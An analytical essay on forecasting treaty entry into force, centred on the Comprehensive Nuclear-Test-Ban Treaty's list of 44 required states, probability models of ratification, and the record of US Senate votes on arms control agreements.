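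- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the conference's 1996 session.
- It appears in one of two tables by the International Atomic Energy Agency, of power reactors (April 1996 edition) or research reactors (December 1995 edition).

A government could withdraw its offer to host a monitoring station, but it could not remove its reactors from a table that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published. Using that table to choose the required states also put Bangladesh, Colombia, Peru and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) on the list, although nobody expected them to test a nuclear weapon.

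Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists four points still in dispute in the summer of 1996. The draft allowed nuclear powers to keep developing weapons through computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. It contained no direct commitment to further disarmament. It froze the differences between the nuclear powers' levels of development. Critics also feared that requiring all 44 states to ratify would endanger the treaty.

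India was an early supporter of a test ban. In 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing. By 1996 its government wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons by a fixed date, and argued that a ban that let them keep using laboratory methods would preserve their lead. In June it told the conference that it would not sign the draft. It also objected to a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on India's ratification, which it saw as pressure on a sovereign decision.

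The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus. Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, then took the text to the General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. The assembly did so on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. This bypassed India's veto over the text, but Article XIV still gave India a veto over entry into force.

Patricia Lewis, who directed the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiation. In her account, states burdened the treaty with these provisions because they believed they could not otherwise agree on it. If so, the list changed both factors in the adoption formula, making signature by Russia and the United Kingdom more likely and entry into force much less likely. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the same treaty with an easier clause would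 have had the same chance of signature.

### The nine missing states

In September 2025 the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, 35 of them from the 44 Annex 2 states. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and there are now 188 signatures. Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

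The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, lists when each Annex 2 state signed and ratified. Nine of these states have no ratification in place.

| State | Signed | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24 Sep 1996 | None |
| Egypt | 14 Oct 1996 | None |
| India | No | None |
| Iran | 24 Sep 1996 | None |
| Israel | 25 Sep 1996 | None |
| North Korea | No | None |
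| Pakistan | No | None |
| Russia | 24 Sep 1996 | Ratified in 2000, revoked in November 2023 |
| United States | 24 Sep 1996 | None; the Senate voted against approval in 1999 |

Seven of the nine Annex 2 states without a ratification in place have nuclear weapons. All nine of the world's nuclear-armed states are on the Annex 2 list, and only two of them, the United Kingdom and France, have a ratification in place (22%). Of the 35 other states on the list, 33 have ratified (94%).

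Thirteen Annex 2 states had ratified by the end of 1998 and 30 by the end of 2000, including Russia. Only six more have ratified in the 26 years since, most recently Indonesia in February 2012. Lewis counted nine Annex 2 states that had not ratified at the end of 2008. The number is still nine today because Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

Some sources still count only eight missing ratifications, which treats Russia as a ratifier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a page it stopped updating in April 2026, says the treaty needs eight more key countries, although the page's own timeline records Russia's revocation. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant in September, counts 36 Annex 2 ratifications including Russia's, then reports the revocation a few sentences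 later. Its worldwide total of 179 excludes Russia. A quick check for any page is whether its worldwide and Annex 2 totals treat Russia the same way.

Article XIV also provides for conferences to speed up ratification. Ratifying states can hold them from three years after the treaty opened for signature, and can decide by consensus on measures "consistent with international law". The fourteenth took place in New York on 26 September 2025, with the Philippines and Sweden in the chair. As Bjertén (2025) reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, three of the nine missing states made statements:

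- China spoke, as did Egypt and Israel, and Iran used a right of reply to answer Israel.
- Egypt said it was not viable to call for entry into force without also addressing universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers' duty to disarm.
- Israel cited gaps in monitoring in the Middle East and said its ratification would depend on the situation in the region.

At the conference, Slovakia said entry into force had become even less realistic, and El Salvador complained that speakers were addressing a practically empty room. In the final declaration, the participating states called the prospect of entry into force "unclear" and regretted both the lack of progress among the required states that have not ratified and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification. The measures they adopted were all forms of encouragement, such as regional seminars, coordinators, a contact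 list of volunteer countries and legal assistance. Only Papua New Guinea had ratified since the previous conference in 2023, and it is not one of the 44 required states.

Until the treaty enters into force, states cannot use its mechanisms for disputed cases, including on-site inspections. In February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates, had recorded two very small seismic events near that time and place. Both were far too small for the network to identify as nuclear tests, which it can do at yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, said that these data alone could not establish the cause.

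### Multiplying 44 probabilities

If each of the 44 states ratifies with the same probability, and no state's decision affects another's, the chance that all of them ratify is that probability raised to the 44th power.

| Chance that each state ratifies | Expected number missing | All 44 ratify | At least 42 ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 | 64% | 99% |
| 98% | 0.9 | 41% | 94% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 10% | 62% |
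| 90% | 4.4 | 1% | 17% |

If each of the 44 required states has a 95% chance of ratifying, one or two will probably not ratify. For the treaty to have an even chance of entering into force, each state would need a 98.4% chance of ratifying. The 95% row is realistic, since 179 of the test ban's 188 signatories (95%) have ratified. If the clause had allowed the treaty to enter into force without any two of the 44, the chance in that row would rise from 10% to 62%.

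Independence is a poor assumption, because the same events influence many governments at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that relations between the major powers are good, in which case each state ratifies with a probability of 99%, and a 20% chance that they are bad, in which case the probability is 79%. Each state's overall chance is still 95%, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95. The chance that all 44 ratify is now

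0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.00003 = 0.51

or 51%, five times the figure for independent states. When states tend to move together, multiplying their individual chances gives too low an answer. If they moved in perfect step, the chance that all 44 ratify would be 95%. The reverse would hold if one state's ratification made others less likely to ratify, for example because they could enjoy the treaty's benefits from outside. This seems a weaker force under a closed list, where there is no treaty in force until the last state joins.

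Assuming that every state is equally likely to ratify, by contrast, usually makes the estimate too high. If 43 states each have a 99% chance of ratifying and one has a 10% chance, the average is 97%. Forty-four independent states at 97% would all ratify about 26% of the time, but the chance for this group is 0.99^43 × 0.10, or 6.5%. The test ban's required states are more like this uneven group, because their reluctance is concentrated among the states with nuclear weapons.

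Whether or not either assumption holds, the chance that every state ratifies cannot exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If North Korea had a 5% chance of ratifying the test ban in the next ten years, the treaty would have at most a 5% chance of entering into force in that time, whatever the United States and China did. When a treaty has a long, fixed list of required states, it is therefore more useful to study the two or three most reluctant ones than to estimate every state's chance of ratifying.

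A long wait also gives states time to change their minds. Annex 2 states have held ratifications for roughly 900 country-years, and one state has revoked its ratification, a rate of about 0.1% per state per year. At that rate, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the 35 current ratifications will be revoked in the next decade. Because this estimate rests on a single revocation, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, forecasters should allow for the count falling below 35.

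### What low thresholds buy

Four recent treaties required only a set number of ratifications, and all entered into force within three and a half years of opening for signature. Several of the states with the largest armed forces did not join.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 40 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
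| Cluster munitions convention | 30 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | United States (signed only), Russia, India, Pakistan |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 50 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

One argument for a low threshold is that no single government can hold up the rest. States that want a rule can bring it into force soon, set up its institutions, and use it to press and embarrass the states outside. A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications can also create a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention received its 65th ratification in October 1996, which fixed its entry into force for 29 April 1997. Governments that expected to join eventually had a reason to hurry, because the first parties would set up the new organisation. The United States and China both deposited their ratifications four days before the treaty took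 effect.

The case against is that the treaty may bind only the states that gave up nothing, as has happened with the nuclear weapons ban. *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear powers planned to attend the ban's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026. The ban's members are complying with it, but its scientific advisers report that the nuclear-armed states have been enlarging their arsenals, and that further growth is expected or possible in all of them except Israel.

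A closed list protects states from being bound while their rivals are free. That matters most when the restriction is a heavy burden and a rival could gain by continuing the restricted activity. A government may also find it easier to get approval at home by promising that the treaty won't take effect until named competitors have ratified. But every listed state gets a veto, including any that never wanted the treaty. As Johnson put it, the interests of the many governments that wanted early entry into force became hostage "to the domestic politics of a few".

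A compromise is to require ratification by a few named states plus a set number of others. This works if the drafters can identify the indispensable states and those states want the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force quickly because the three states it named were its chief sponsors, but the clause did not bring in China or France.

As a rough test of these designs, the table uses CTBTO's ratification dates to show when the test ban would have entered into force under the clauses of other treaties, assuming the dates would have been the same.

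| Clause borrowed from | Ratifications needed | Test ban in force |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 40 | January 2000 |
| Arms Trade Treaty or nuclear weapons ban | 50 | January 2000 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | March 2001 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, United Kingdom and Russia, plus 40 | Still not in force |
| Test ban's own Article XIV | 44 listed states | Still not in force |

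Any of the simple ratification counts would have brought the test ban into force within five years of signature, with the United Kingdom, France and Russia as parties and the United States, China and India outside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's formula would not have, because it requires ratification by three named states, including the United States, which did not ratify the test ban. A single required state that refuses to ratify keeps a treaty out of force whether the list has three names or 44.

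The table probably overstates how well a simple numerical threshold would have worked. Some of the states that ratified in 1998 and 1999 might have held back if the treaty had been about to bind them, rather than waiting for India and North Korea. Russia and the United Kingdom, which had pressed for the list of 44 required states, are obvious candidates. But if Russia had ratified anyway and the treaty had entered into force, Russia could not simply have revoked its ratification in 2023. It would have had to withdraw under Article IX, which requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving.

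### Bringing the test ban into force without all 44

Supporters have looked for ways around Annex 2 for years, but the treaty offers few. It can be amended only after it enters into force, so ratifying states cannot use Article VII now to shorten the list of 44 states. Even then, a single party's negative vote would defeat an amendment. A simplified procedure for technical changes covers parts of the treaty's protocol but not the list. Johnson wrote in 2013 that governments did not consider amending the text desirable or feasible.

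The Article XIV conferences can adopt measures to accelerate ratification, but they cannot waive the ratification requirement. Negotiators discussed a waiver in 1996, and *Unfinished Business* describes the options then under discussion in a section headed "Numbers, lists and waivers", but the final text does not include a waiver.

The main legal route left is provisional application, in which the states that have ratified would agree to apply the treaty among themselves until all 44 had ratified. States seldom do this. It would bind the participants without waiting for the nine holdouts, and it might allow them to use more of the verification system on one another's territory. But it would not bind the holdouts, which include most of the countries that might test a nuclear weapon, and it might reduce the pressure on them to ratify. In her 2009 history, Johnson described provisional application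 as something to use "only as a last resort", but by 2013 she was presenting it as one of two options if the 44 remained out of reach.

Her other option is political, with governments continuing to strengthen the treaty's organisation and the general rejection of nuclear testing until the ban holds in practice, whatever its legal status. That leaves open whether the ban has any legal force for states that have not ratified the treaty. One argument is that it has become customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through consistent practice and a belief that the practice is obligatory. Carlson (2019) considers it disputable whether the ban has become customary law and whether it has become a norm in practice.

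The ratifying states could also write a new treaty with the same ban and an entry-into-force clause that is easier to meet. Each of them would have to ratify again, and the result would resemble the nuclear weapons ban, which is in force but lacks most of the states that matter. None of these proposals would count as a success in an estimate that requires all the nuclear powers to be bound.

### Reading the clause before using a base rate

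The usual mistake at this stage is to apply a general base rate without reading the clause. Article XIV of the test ban required India's ratification, and India had voted against the treaty two weeks before it opened for signature in September 1996. A forecaster who gave India a one-in-five chance of reversing its position within ten years would have had to put the treaty's chance of entering into force in that time at 20% at most. The general base rate was much higher. All nine universal arms treaties signed before 1993 had entered into force, which under Laplace's rule gives 10 out of 11, or 91%. But none of the nine had needed ratification by a state that had already refused, so their record was no reason to raise the 20% estimate.

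An ambitious treaty need not stall as the test ban has. The nuclear weapons ban entered into force even though every nuclear power opposed it, because its clause gave none of them a veto.

Before a treaty has a text, a forecaster has to guess the clause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the negotiators choose a simple number, a 30% chance that they require every member of a small group, and a 20% chance that they write a long closed list. The record gives eight out of eight for simple numbers among the universal treaties and eight out of ten for the bilateral ones, or 90% and 75% after Laplace's correction. There is only one long closed list to go on, so the 20% used for it here is a guess. The chance of entry into force is then

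0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.715

or about 72%. Most of that comes from the simple number, which is the design least likely to bind the major powers. If the treaty only matters when a particular pair of rivals is bound, the forecaster should replace the 90% with the chance that both rivals ratify. With an invented figure of 50% for that, the total falls to 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.04, or about 52%.

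## Estimating approval by the US Senate

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, and the Senate voted it down three years later. Any treaty that depends on American membership needs the Senate's approval. The Senate has formally rejected very few treaties, but most treaties that fail there never come to a vote. A forecaster who counts only the rejections will therefore overestimate the chance of approval.

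### From submission to ratification

The president decides whether and when to send a signed treaty to the Senate. President Bill Clinton submitted the nuclear test ban treaty on 22 September 1997, almost a year after signing it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997), which includes his message.

The Senate refers each treaty to its Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can recommend approval, recommend rejection, send the treaty to the full Senate without a recommendation, or do nothing. If a two-year Congress ends after the committee has reported a treaty but before the full Senate has finished with it, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

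Once the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader normally decides when to bring it up. Senators can first amend the text by a simple majority, although the other countries would then have to accept the change. Senators often agree to skip this stage and go straight to the resolution of ratification, the document that gives the Senate's advice and consent. They can attach conditions to the resolution, again by a simple majority. These conditions, which include reservations, understandings and declarations, set out how the United States will interpret or carry out the treaty.

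In the final vote, approval needs two thirds of the senators present and voting, which is 67 votes if all 100 vote, 66 if 99 do, and 65 if 97 do. Supporters need two votes for every vote against, while an absence only slightly lowers the number required. If the Senate approves the treaty, the president may ratify it but does not have to.

A treaty that loses a vote stays in the Senate until the Senate returns it to the president, on its own initiative or at the president's request. GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of precedents printed by the government's publishing office, includes two rulings on the Treaty of Versailles. The Senate could keep the treaty for another attempt after rejecting it in November 1919, but once it had failed to approve the treaty again in March 1920 and ordered its return, nobody could ask for a new vote. The Senate has also cleared out old treaties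 in batches, in 1937, 1947 and 1952, including some that had waited since 1910.

The test ban stayed with the Senate after its defeat, so a president could ask for a second vote without resubmitting it, but none has taken place. Roll Call's *World Grows Impatient for Senate to Ratify Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) reported that the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, said there had been "no discussion" of a committee vote on it.

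### Why most failed treaties never get a vote

Senators who support a treaty have little reason to force a vote they expect to lose. The treaty doesn't lapse, so they can wait for an election, a new president or better relations with the other country. Opponents have little reason to force a vote either, because a treaty left in committee binds the United States no more than a rejected one. They would also find it hard to end consideration formally, since postponing a treaty indefinitely takes two thirds of the votes, as approval does.

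By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. Lawfare's *Senate Approves Two More Treaties, Bringing Obama Administration's Treaty Record to Fifteen* counts 163 approvals during George W. Bush's presidency and 15 during Barack Obama's. Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reports that the Senate approved six more of Obama's treaties after he left office. Adding these figures gives 1,707 approvals, which is somewhat low because it omits treaties approved in 2000 and most of those approved after 2016 that other presidents submitted.

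The number of rejections rises by one because the Senate voted 61–38 on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities on 4 December 2012, five votes short of two thirds, according to its own record, *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. That makes 22 rejections, assuming the figure for 1999 already includes the test ban. It probably does, since *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf 2015) quotes an unnamed analyst who also counted 22. The same analyst counted another 108 treaties that Congress blocked by refusing to vote.

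| Outcome | Treaties | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | about 1,707 | 93% |
| Rejected in a vote | 22 | 1% |
| Blocked without a vote (to 2015) | 108 | 6% |

The Senate approved 99% of the treaties it voted on. The rate falls to 93% if treaties that never had a vote count as failures, and those treaties make up 108 of the 130 failures, or 83%. The 108 is the least certain figure because some of those treaties may still win approval. The online list in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* doesn't show how many are pending today, because it mixes them with approved ones such as Montenegro's accession to NATO.

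Neither rate is a good basis for forecasting approval of arms control treaties. Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, points out that many of the treaties in the analyst's tally dealt with economic and commercial matters between countries that wanted to cooperate, and far fewer limited the weapons of potential enemies.

### Fifteen arms control agreements in the Senate

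Kreps and colleagues' list of 15 agreements between Washington and Moscow also records how each party's senators voted. The percentages below are shares of the senators who voted.

| Agreement and year of signature | Signing president's party | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Democrat | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Democrat | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
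| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Democrat | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Republican | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Republican | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II (1979) | Democrat | Withdrawn | – | – |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
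| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Republican | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I (1991) | Republican | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II (1993) | Republican | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Democrat | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) | Republican | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START (2010) | Democrat | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

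The Senate approved 13 of the 15 (87%). One of the 13, the SALT I Interim Agreement, did not need a two-thirds vote, because President Richard Nixon submitted it to both houses as an executive agreement. Without it, the Senate approved 12 of 14 (86%).

Several vote dates in the original data need checking. Kreps and colleagues date the START I vote to 1994, but Woolf puts the Senate's consent in 1992 and the treaty's entry into force in 1994. A Republican was president in 1992 and a Democrat in 1994, so the later date wrongly makes it look as if one party signed the treaty and the other took it through the Senate. The years Kreps and colleagues give for the votes on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) and the European conventional forces treaty (1992) are also the years those treaties entered into force, so forecasters who need exact dates should look them up.

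For the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, their table gives a 94–0 vote in 2002, but their text gives 95–0 in March 2003. The table above uses the second figure because they cite a newspaper report of the approval from that month. Their figure of 90% of Democrats voting for New START cannot be right either. With 32% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats in favor, a 71–26 result would have required about 69 Democrats, and the party held 57 seats. Nearly every Democrat must have voted for it. These corrections don't change which agreements the Senate approved.

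In a broader count, Woolf finds that the United States signed around 20 arms control agreements affecting its own weapons or military activities in the 60 years to 2015. The Senate voted against one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It also held no vote on SALT II, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention at times when it would probably have rejected them, though it later approved the last two.

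### Four treaties that ran into trouble

In 1976, President Gerald Ford submitted to the Senate the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions. At the hearings, many senators doubted that the United States could measure the size of Soviet tests from seismic readings. The Senate held no vote and called for negotiations on more direct monitoring at the test sites. Talks did not resume until 1987, and they led to new verification protocols and the Senate's approval in 1990. This is the only one of Woolf's four cases in which the United States went back to negotiate changes that senators wanted.

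The Chemical Weapons Convention took less time and needed no new negotiation. Clinton submitted it in November 1993, and the Senate held hearings between 1994 and 1996. Supporters planned a vote for September 1996 but postponed it until after the presidential election because they were unsure they had the votes. Senators then faced a deadline, since the convention would enter into force at the end of April 1997. They approved it that month by 74–26, seven votes more than required, with nearly 30 conditions on how the United States would implement it.

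The test ban had a harder time in committee. Jesse Helms, its chairman, wrote to Clinton in January 1998 that the treaty was "very low" on the committee's list of priorities, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2005). Democrats pressed for action, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership scheduled a vote at short notice. Supporters realised they would lose and tried to postpone it, but could not get every senator to agree. The treaty received 48 votes out of 99, 18 short of the 66 it needed.

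The debate was mainly about verification and the condition of the American stockpile. Opponents argued that a country could hide a small test, for example by exploding the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. They also objected that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so other governments might allow themselves very small ones. Supporters replied that the treaty would give the United States a worldwide network of sensors and the right to request on-site inspections, and that tests small enough to escape detection would do little to improve an arsenal.

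Opponents pointed out that warheads in the stockpile age and that the United States might one day need a test to find or repair a fault. They thought the scientific programme meant to replace testing was years from being proven. Supporters said that the country had already stopped testing in 1992, that the weapons laboratories would review the warheads every year, and that a president could withdraw from the treaty if a serious fault appeared.

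The United States has since spent heavily on both tasks, though far more on the stockpile. Another Congressional Research Service report, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, gives a 2016 budget of $8.8 billion for the nuclear weapons programme, which maintains the stockpile without testing. The administration asked for $33 million that year for the monitoring organisation.

SALT II failed without a vote. President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979. Critics saw weaknesses in its terms and worried about the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and Carter withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Woolf thinks support was probably too weak for approval even before the invasion. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close to winning approval, and they base their explanation of Senate approval partly on his attempt.

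### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues try to explain how less hawkish presidents have won approval for arms treaties, when people often say that only a hawk can make peace, as Nixon, a committed anti-communist, did by going to China. They argue that a dovish president can usually get a treaty through but has to make larger concessions, typically by promising extra military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

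Their model has three main players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator is the one whose vote brings the total to two thirds. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence and knows as much as the president about the other country. Each player values both domestic spending and military strength:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the player's country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how much the player cares about relative strength. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. A player's U is highest when m = √(g × f) − f.

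Suppose the rival spends 10% of its resources on its military and the United States spends 20%. A hawk with g = 0.9 wants to spend √0.09 − 0.10 = 20%, which is the present level. A dove with g = 0.4 wants to spend √0.04 − 0.10 = 10%, and so would cut military spending in half even without a treaty. If the rival actually reduced its share to 5%, the hawk would want to spend about 16% and the dove about 9%.

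This difference creates the dove's problem, which is that a senator learns nothing from the dove's signature on a treaty that cuts spending to 16%, since the dove would have signed it anyway. The hawk would prefer not to cut at all unless the rival keeps its side, so a senator can infer from the hawk's signature that the hawk believes it will.

The game then runs in four steps:

1. The president and the endorser find out whether the rival would comply with a treaty. The pivotal senator has only a rough probability.
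2. The president agrees on a treaty with the rival, including how deeply to cut.
3. The endorser decides whether to support the treaty.
4. The pivotal senator sees the endorser's decision and votes.

When a fairly hawkish president proposes a treaty, the pivotal senator approves it without waiting for the endorser. When a dove proposes one, the endorser's opinion matters. An endorser no more hawkish than the pivotal senator will support any safe treaty that this senator could accept, and the senator will then approve it. But senators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and an endorser more hawkish than the pivotal senator may oppose a treaty that the pivotal senator would have accepted with full information. The president can then propose smaller cuts that the endorser will support, or ask for deeper cuts and risk rejection.

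The president can also offer the endorser a side payment, such as a new weapons programme, in return for support. In the model, other senators can still learn from an endorsement won this way, because the endorser asks for more when the rival is likely to cheat. Suppose an endorser would accept $5 billion in extra spending for a safe treaty but would want $20 billion for an unsafe one. A senator who sees the endorser settle for $5 billion can infer that the treaty is safe. The price rises with the depth of the arms cuts, and a president may decide that it is too high.

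The model also allows for senators from the other party who gain from denying the president a success, which affects their votes in the same way as being more hawkish. Growing hostility between the parties should therefore raise the premium, reduce the cuts a president can get approved, and give presidents more reason to avoid the Senate.

### Testing the premium on SALT II and New START

Kreps and colleagues test this by comparing two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Democrats held a 55–45 Senate majority in 1972, but Nixon conceded little to get SALT I approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for a new submarine and a new bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been determined to make those investments anyway. The Senate approved the agreements 88–2.

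Carter needed far more help. Two days after the 1978 congressional elections, an adviser told the White House that it would have to keep all its existing votes and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Carter's team looked first to Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, who compared the treaty to appeasement. They then tried the Republican leader, Howard Baker, who was preparing to run for president and came out against it. Their last hope was Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn wanted the defence budget to rise by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted through the autumn, but on 12 December he announced an increase of around 4%.

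By then the Foreign Relations Committee had sent the treaty to the full Senate by a vote of 9–6. But that year senators had learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. The invasion of Afghanistan came two weeks after Carter's budget announcement. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the treaty would have passed in the second half of August. If he is right, a delay of a few months prevented its approval.

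The second pair of treaties differs in a similar way. George W. Bush's Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty had almost no verification of its own, and Senator John Kerry called it one of the flimsiest the Senate had ever considered. The Senate rejected his attempt to strengthen it, 50–45, and then approved the treaty unanimously. Obama's New START set a lower limit on warheads and created a new inspection system, but he needed at least nine Republican votes to get it approved.

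Obama offered $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted New START to the Senate in May 2010. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the senator other Republicans trusted to negotiate, at least 30 times. In November the administration raised the offer to about $85 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty instead. Obama also promised that the treaty would not limit missile defence, and secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents endorsed it. The Senate approved it 71–26, six votes more than it needed.

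The cases fit the main prediction, that Democratic presidents conceded more than Republican presidents for similar treaties, but they fit some details less well. Nunn was slightly to the left of the pivotal senator on a standard measure of voting records, so he was not the hawkish endorser that the model describes. Kyl received two offers and still opposed the treaty, which suggests that a president can make many of the concessions without getting the endorsement. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the president's reputation from the effect of circumstances. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, the two parties were further apart, and New START contained new inspection rules that senators could dispute. The case studies also leave out the test ban, the one arms control treaty that a Democratic president lost in a vote.

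If a respected hawk has stated conditions for supporting the treaty and the president can meet them, the Senate is much more likely to approve it than a count of declared supporters would suggest.

### Does the president's party matter?

The Senate approved all nine agreements on the list that Republican presidents signed, and four of the six that Democrats signed. Classifying agreements by the president in office when the Senate considered them gives the same totals, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty moves from the Democrats to the Republicans and START II moves from the Republicans to the Democrats.

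This is weak evidence of a party effect. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have been among the six Democratic ones with a probability of

6/15 × 5/14 = 1/7

or about 14%. A time limit narrows the gap further. The two test treaties that waited until 1990 both had Republican signatures, so Republicans won approval within five years for seven of nine agreements (78%) and Democrats for four of six (67%).

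The change in Republican votes is clearer. In every vote before 1999, at least 76% of Republicans supported the agreement. Only 7% supported the test ban and 32% supported New START, though all of them voted for Bush's treaty between the two. At least 96% of Democrats supported every agreement put forward by a Republican president. Republicans have also resisted other kinds of treaty. In 2012, eight voted for the disabilities convention and 38 voted against it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219*.

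Republican support has fallen for treaties signed by Democrats but so far shows no sign of falling for treaties signed by Republicans. This pattern is based on only three votes since 1999, and the only one on a treaty signed by a Republican was in 2003. Outcomes have changed less than vote margins. The Senate has approved four of the five major arms treaties signed since January 1993 (the Chemical Weapons Convention, START II, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty and New START).

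Presidents have also sent the Senate far fewer treaties. Slides published by the Midcoast Forum show the number in each two-year Congress:

| Congresses | Treaties per Congress (average) |
|---|---|
| 1989–2000 (Bush senior, Clinton) | 42 |
| 2001–2008 (Bush junior) | 24 |
| 2009–2016 (Obama) | 10 |
| 2017–2022 (Trump, Biden) | 3 |

The fall may have begun before 2009. The United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade, according to *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* (2014). There has been no recovery since 2022. In August 2026, the Foreign Relations Committee's list contained nothing that Donald Trump had submitted since he returned to the presidency in January 2025. The newest item, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on criminal investigations, was dated a few days before his return.

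The Senate has also been slow to approve the treaties it did receive. By the time of Just Security's count, it had approved 21 of the 38 that Obama submitted (55%). The decline in submissions makes past approval rates a less reliable guide, because a president who expects to lose may not submit a treaty, or may choose an instrument that needs no two-thirds vote. Approval rates for submitted treaties therefore overstate the chance that the Senate will approve a newly signed one.

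### Counting votes in the Senate of 2027

From January 2027 the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans (CBS News, 2026). The Democratic figure includes two senators who sit with the Democrats but are not party members (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Alaska certified the last undecided race on 23 November, with a margin of over four points, and the losing candidates had until early December to contest it (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*).

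That Senate will sit until January 2029, with a Republican president throughout. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty that Trump submits needs 67 votes. If every Republican supported it, it would need 23 of the 56 Democrats (41%). The table shows how many Democrats it would need at other levels of Republican support, using past votes as examples.

| Republican support | Past example | Republican votes | Democratic votes needed |
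|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 44 | 23 of 56 (41%) |
| 80% | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 35 | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| 50% | – | 22 | 45 of 56 (80%) |
| 32% | New START | 14 | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| 25% | – | 11 | 56 of 56 (100%) |
| 7% | Test ban | 3 | 64, which is impossible |

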